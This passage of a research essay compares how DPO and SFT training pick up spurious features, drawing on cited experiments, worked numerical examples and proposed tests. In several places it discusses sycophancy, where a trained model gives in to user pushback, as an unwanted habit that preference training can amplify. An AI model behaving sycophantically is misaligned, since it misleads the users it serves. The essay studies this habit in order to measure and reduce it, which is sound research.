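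If squeezing causes a shortcut, DPO should strengthen habits the starting model already has, even when they are equally common in chosen and rejected answers. Swapping the labels shouldn't consistently reverse the effect. Under the contrast account, swapping the labels should reverse the effect, and a habit equally common in both sets should stay about the same.

Two of the clearest results fit the contrast account better than displacement. Geng and colleagues' model wrote far more bold sections after it was trained to prefer answers with three over answers with two, far fewer after the reverse, and about as many as before when both answers had three. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, sycophancy rose with the original labels and fell almost to zero when the labels were swapped. Their comparison of seven contrastive objectives also counts against displacement as the main cause, because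 sycophancy rose as much under APO-Zero, which is designed to make chosen answers more likely, as under DPO.

Displacement is a better explanation for some of DPO's failures. In the code-completion experiment, where DPO collapsed but ORPO did as well as SFT, the two completions in most pairs were nearly identical. In Mahesh's experiment, both answers in the example pair began with "ambitious and", and after DPO most of the model's sentences contained neither kind of trait word.

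Displacement might also explain why Tulu 2 did so badly after DPO on pairs in which the shorter answer was always preferred. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often have a longer rejected answer, so this dataset should be especially prone to displacement. The chosen answers' log-probabilities during those runs would show whether it occurred.

A more direct test would prevent displacement without changing the pairs. Chen and colleagues' reward calibration method rescales the gradients so that $d_w/d_l=\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$. Suppose the gradients for the chosen and rejected answers have lengths of 1 and 1.5 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. An ordinary DPO step lowers both log-probabilities, with changes proportional to −0.20 for the chosen answer and −1.05 for the rejected one. With calibration, the chosen answer's log-probability rises instead, and the corresponding values are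 +0.24 and −0.37.

An experimenter could plant a closing phrase in the chosen answers and run DPO with and without calibration. If calibration stops the chosen answers from losing probability but the model still overuses the phrase, displacement isn't the cause. If the overuse disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because calibration also adds some imitation by giving extra weight to the chosen answer. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reduces the squeezing effect by changing the optimiser instead, which could provide a second check.

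Calibration improved general performance unevenly. It raised Mistral 7B's average score after DPO from 24.3 to 36.4, but Qwen2.5 7B's only from 44.8 to 45.3. The Mistral run without calibration seems to have failed, since it scored 22.7% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing gives about 25%. But it also solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems, almost as many as with calibration, which a broken model would be unlikely to do.

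Chen and colleagues also find that separate weights for the two answers don't guarantee that the chosen answer keeps its probability. DDRO has separate weights but still failed to preserve that probability on Pythia 2.8B. They didn't train KTO, which also has separate weights.

Lowering the probability of rejected answers might affect behaviour most on prompts unlike the training data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates DPO's loss into a part that raises the probability of chosen answers and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The first part has most of the effect on familiar data, while the second influences behaviour on unfamiliar data later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO to generalise better than SFT. The same mechanism could spread an unwanted habit, such as giving in to pushback, even if the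 training data contain little pushback. Removing each part of the loss in turn and measuring sycophancy would test this.

### Generating an answer and telling two answers apart

The idea that SFT resists shortcuts because it has to reproduce whole answers comes from research on classifiers. A discriminative classifier learns the probability of a label given an input. A generative classifier learns what inputs with each label look like, then picks the label under which the input is most likely:

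$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\; p(x\mid y)\,p(y).$$

A discriminative classifier can stop learning once an easy cue separates most examples, but a generative classifier still has to predict the rest of the input. DPO resembles a discriminative classifier because it learns to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. SFT is closer to a generative classifier because its loss covers every token.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) compared generative and discriminative classifiers on five benchmarks where cues from training become unreliable. Generative classifiers did better on the hardest groups or on new data in all five. Most of these comparisons used different architectures for the two types, but one experiment used the same language-model architecture for both. The task was to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, where mentions of groups such as Muslims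 or women can act as a false cue. The table gives each model's accuracy overall and on the group where it did worst.

| What the model learns to predict | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| The label from the comment | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then its label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| The comment from its label | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier gained 25.7 points on the worst group but lost 11.6 overall. The middle row matters for the analogy with SFT because it shows that learning to generate text gave no protection unless the model predicted the text from the label.

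Li and colleagues offer evidence for why this happens. In the discriminative model, the gradients from comments that fit the false cue soon became very small, so the model learned little more from them, while the generative model kept learning from them. But in a simple simulation, the generative classifier ignored the false cue only when the real one was very consistent. When the researchers made the real cue noisier, the discriminative classifier did better on both ordinary data and the worst group.

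In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for text. They rewrote film reviews so that positive ones usually used Gen Z slang and negative ones sounded like Shakespeare. When the style matched the sentiment in 90% of training reviews, a generative GPT-2 classifier's worst-group accuracy was close to zero, compared with about 27% for BERT, a discriminative model. GPT-2 and BERT differ in architecture and pretraining, but a discriminative model also did better in simulations with small networks of almost equal size.

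The two studies disagree on CivilComments. Kasa and colleagues report that their generative classifier did worse than BERT on the worst group at every model size. In their study, models that predicted the comment and then its label reached 53% to 54% at two sizes, but the same approach gave no benefit in Li and colleagues' test. The studies used different models and different rules for choosing a checkpoint, so the cause isn't clear. *Chroma-VAE*, an earlier paper on classifiers, also found that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning.

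Even if generative classifiers were reliably safer, that would be little evidence about how SFT handles cues in the prompt. SFT trains a model to predict the answer from the prompt, but not to predict the prompt itself, and Li and colleagues class this kind of prediction as discriminative. It is therefore unsurprising that SFT followed the reward labels in Jia and Wu's prompts almost every time.

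For cues in the answer, SFT on chosen answers provides only half of a generative classifier, which would also need a second model trained on rejected answers. Together, the two models could rank an answer by the log of the ratio of their probabilities, which is the same authorship test as DPO's ideal implicit reward. In the 60/40 example, this classifier and DPO both give the closing phrase a score of 0.81, so generating whole answers does not reduce reliance on the phrase. The two approaches could still differ with limited data, or when quality is hard to represent.

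This suggests a test using the hotel profiles from the tie-training experiments. One model would learn to write the preferred profiles and another the rejected ones, and the difference between their log-probabilities would rank new pairs. If the two models relied on the irrelevant attributes much less than DPO did, that would support the classifier explanation. If they relied on them about as much, that would suggest that the difference between the two sets of profiles matters more than whether a model has to generate them.

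### Training strength and beta

Differences in training strength can hide a gap between methods or create one. Weak training may partly explain DPO's apparent resistance to false cues in the Scale AI experiment, but weak SFT is unlikely to explain the gap that Blank and colleagues found.

The effect of $\beta$ changes during training, which complicates these comparisons. Ren and Sutherland write the strength of each DPO update as $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is close to 1 when the model already separates the answers well. At the start, $a$ is the same for every $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ gives a stronger update. Once the model ranks a pair correctly, a larger $\beta$ also brings $a$ closer to 1, which weakens the update.

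In the 60/40 example, after 12 steps of plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, DPO uses the closing phrase 65% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 53% with $\beta=0.1$. At the optimum, it uses the phrase more often with $\beta=0.1$. Someone running a short experiment could therefore conclude that a low $\beta$ protects against shortcuts, when with enough training it makes them worse. Reporting how often the feature appears at several checkpoints would show this reversal.

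### The starting checkpoint

The same DPO training can move a model's answers in opposite directions, depending on which model it starts from. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used preference pairs from Stack Exchange and a Reddit forum for simple explanations, where people had written both answers. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on each source, starting DPO either from the original model or from one already trained with SFT on the same human answers.

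They used a text-embedding model, which turns each answer into a vector, to measure how far the models' answers were from human ones. When applied after SFT, DPO moved the answers away from human writing in all four combinations of model and source. When applied to the original models, it moved them closer in three of the four. With Qwen on Stack Exchange, for example, DPO increased the distance by 0.051 after SFT but reduced it by 0.028 from the original model. In the exception, the distance rose by 0.016, barely outside the range of −0.009 to 0.015 that they got by comparing random halves of one model's answers.

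However, DPO generally made held-out human answers less likely from both starting points. In their results section, Yuan and colleagues report this for every setting, but in their introduction they report it only for most. A model can therefore write more like people while giving particular human answers less probability.

The contrast account easily explains the results after SFT. The model already writes much like the people in the dataset, so favouring some of their answers over others moves it away from their average. It is harder to explain why the original models moved towards human writing, because whatever both human answers share should mostly cancel out. Yuan and colleagues suggest that DPO learns from the pairs both how people write and which answers they prefer. Alternatively, the preferred answers, which were longer on average, may have contributed more tokens to the gradient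 and so added some imitation.

Running DPO on randomly labelled pairs could distinguish between these explanations. If the original models still moved towards human writing, the preferences could not be the cause. If they no longer did, the movement must have depended on which answers people preferred.

In a related SFT experiment, Yuan and colleagues tested three ways of weighting answers: extra weight on the answers people preferred, extra weight on the answers people liked less, and weights shuffled at random. All three made unseen human answers less likely than SFT with equal weights did. A model can therefore lose the variety of human writing even when its training loss doesn't push rejected answers down.

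But such weighting can't reproduce amplification in the strict sense. Even with all the weight on the chosen answers, SFT at its optimum produces a feature only as often as those answers contain it. Weighted SFT would therefore be a useful control for any experiment in which DPO produces a feature more often than it appears in the chosen answers.

### Comparing methods at the same distance

A fairer comparison would use models trained with each method at several strengths, matched by their KL divergence from the reference model. In the earlier two-feature example, the correct cooking time appears in 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones, while the closing phrase appears in 60% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones. The model initially includes each feature in 50% of its answers.

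| Training, at its optimum | Correct time | Closing phrase | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80% | 60% | 0.21 |
| DPO, $\beta=1$ | 94% | 69% | 0.55 |
| DPO, $\beta=2$ | 80% | 60% | 0.21 |

The two methods give identical models at the same distance. With a symmetrical dataset like this one, a difference in training strength can look just like a difference between the loss functions.

The methods still differ when the rejected answers change. In the earlier dataset, where the phrase appears in 60% of chosen answers and 90% of rejected ones, SFT raises the phrase's rate from 50% to 60%. DPO with $\beta$ at about 4.4 lowers it to 40%, a change of the same size in the opposite direction. No amount of extra SFT on the chosen answers would produce that decrease.

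An experiment could test these explanations by keeping the chosen answers fixed, varying how often the feature appears in the rejected ones, and comparing models at equal KL divergence. The contrast account predicts that DPO's use of the feature will change with the rejected answers while SFT's stays the same. If training strength were the whole explanation, changing the rejected answers would make no difference at a given KL divergence.

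KL divergence is an imperfect measure for this purpose because it counts every kind of change. Two models might have the same divergence, one because of displacement or a new writing style and the other because its answers improved. Comparing models that have improved equally on the intended task would help to check whether a model has a lower rate of the unwanted feature only because it learned less.
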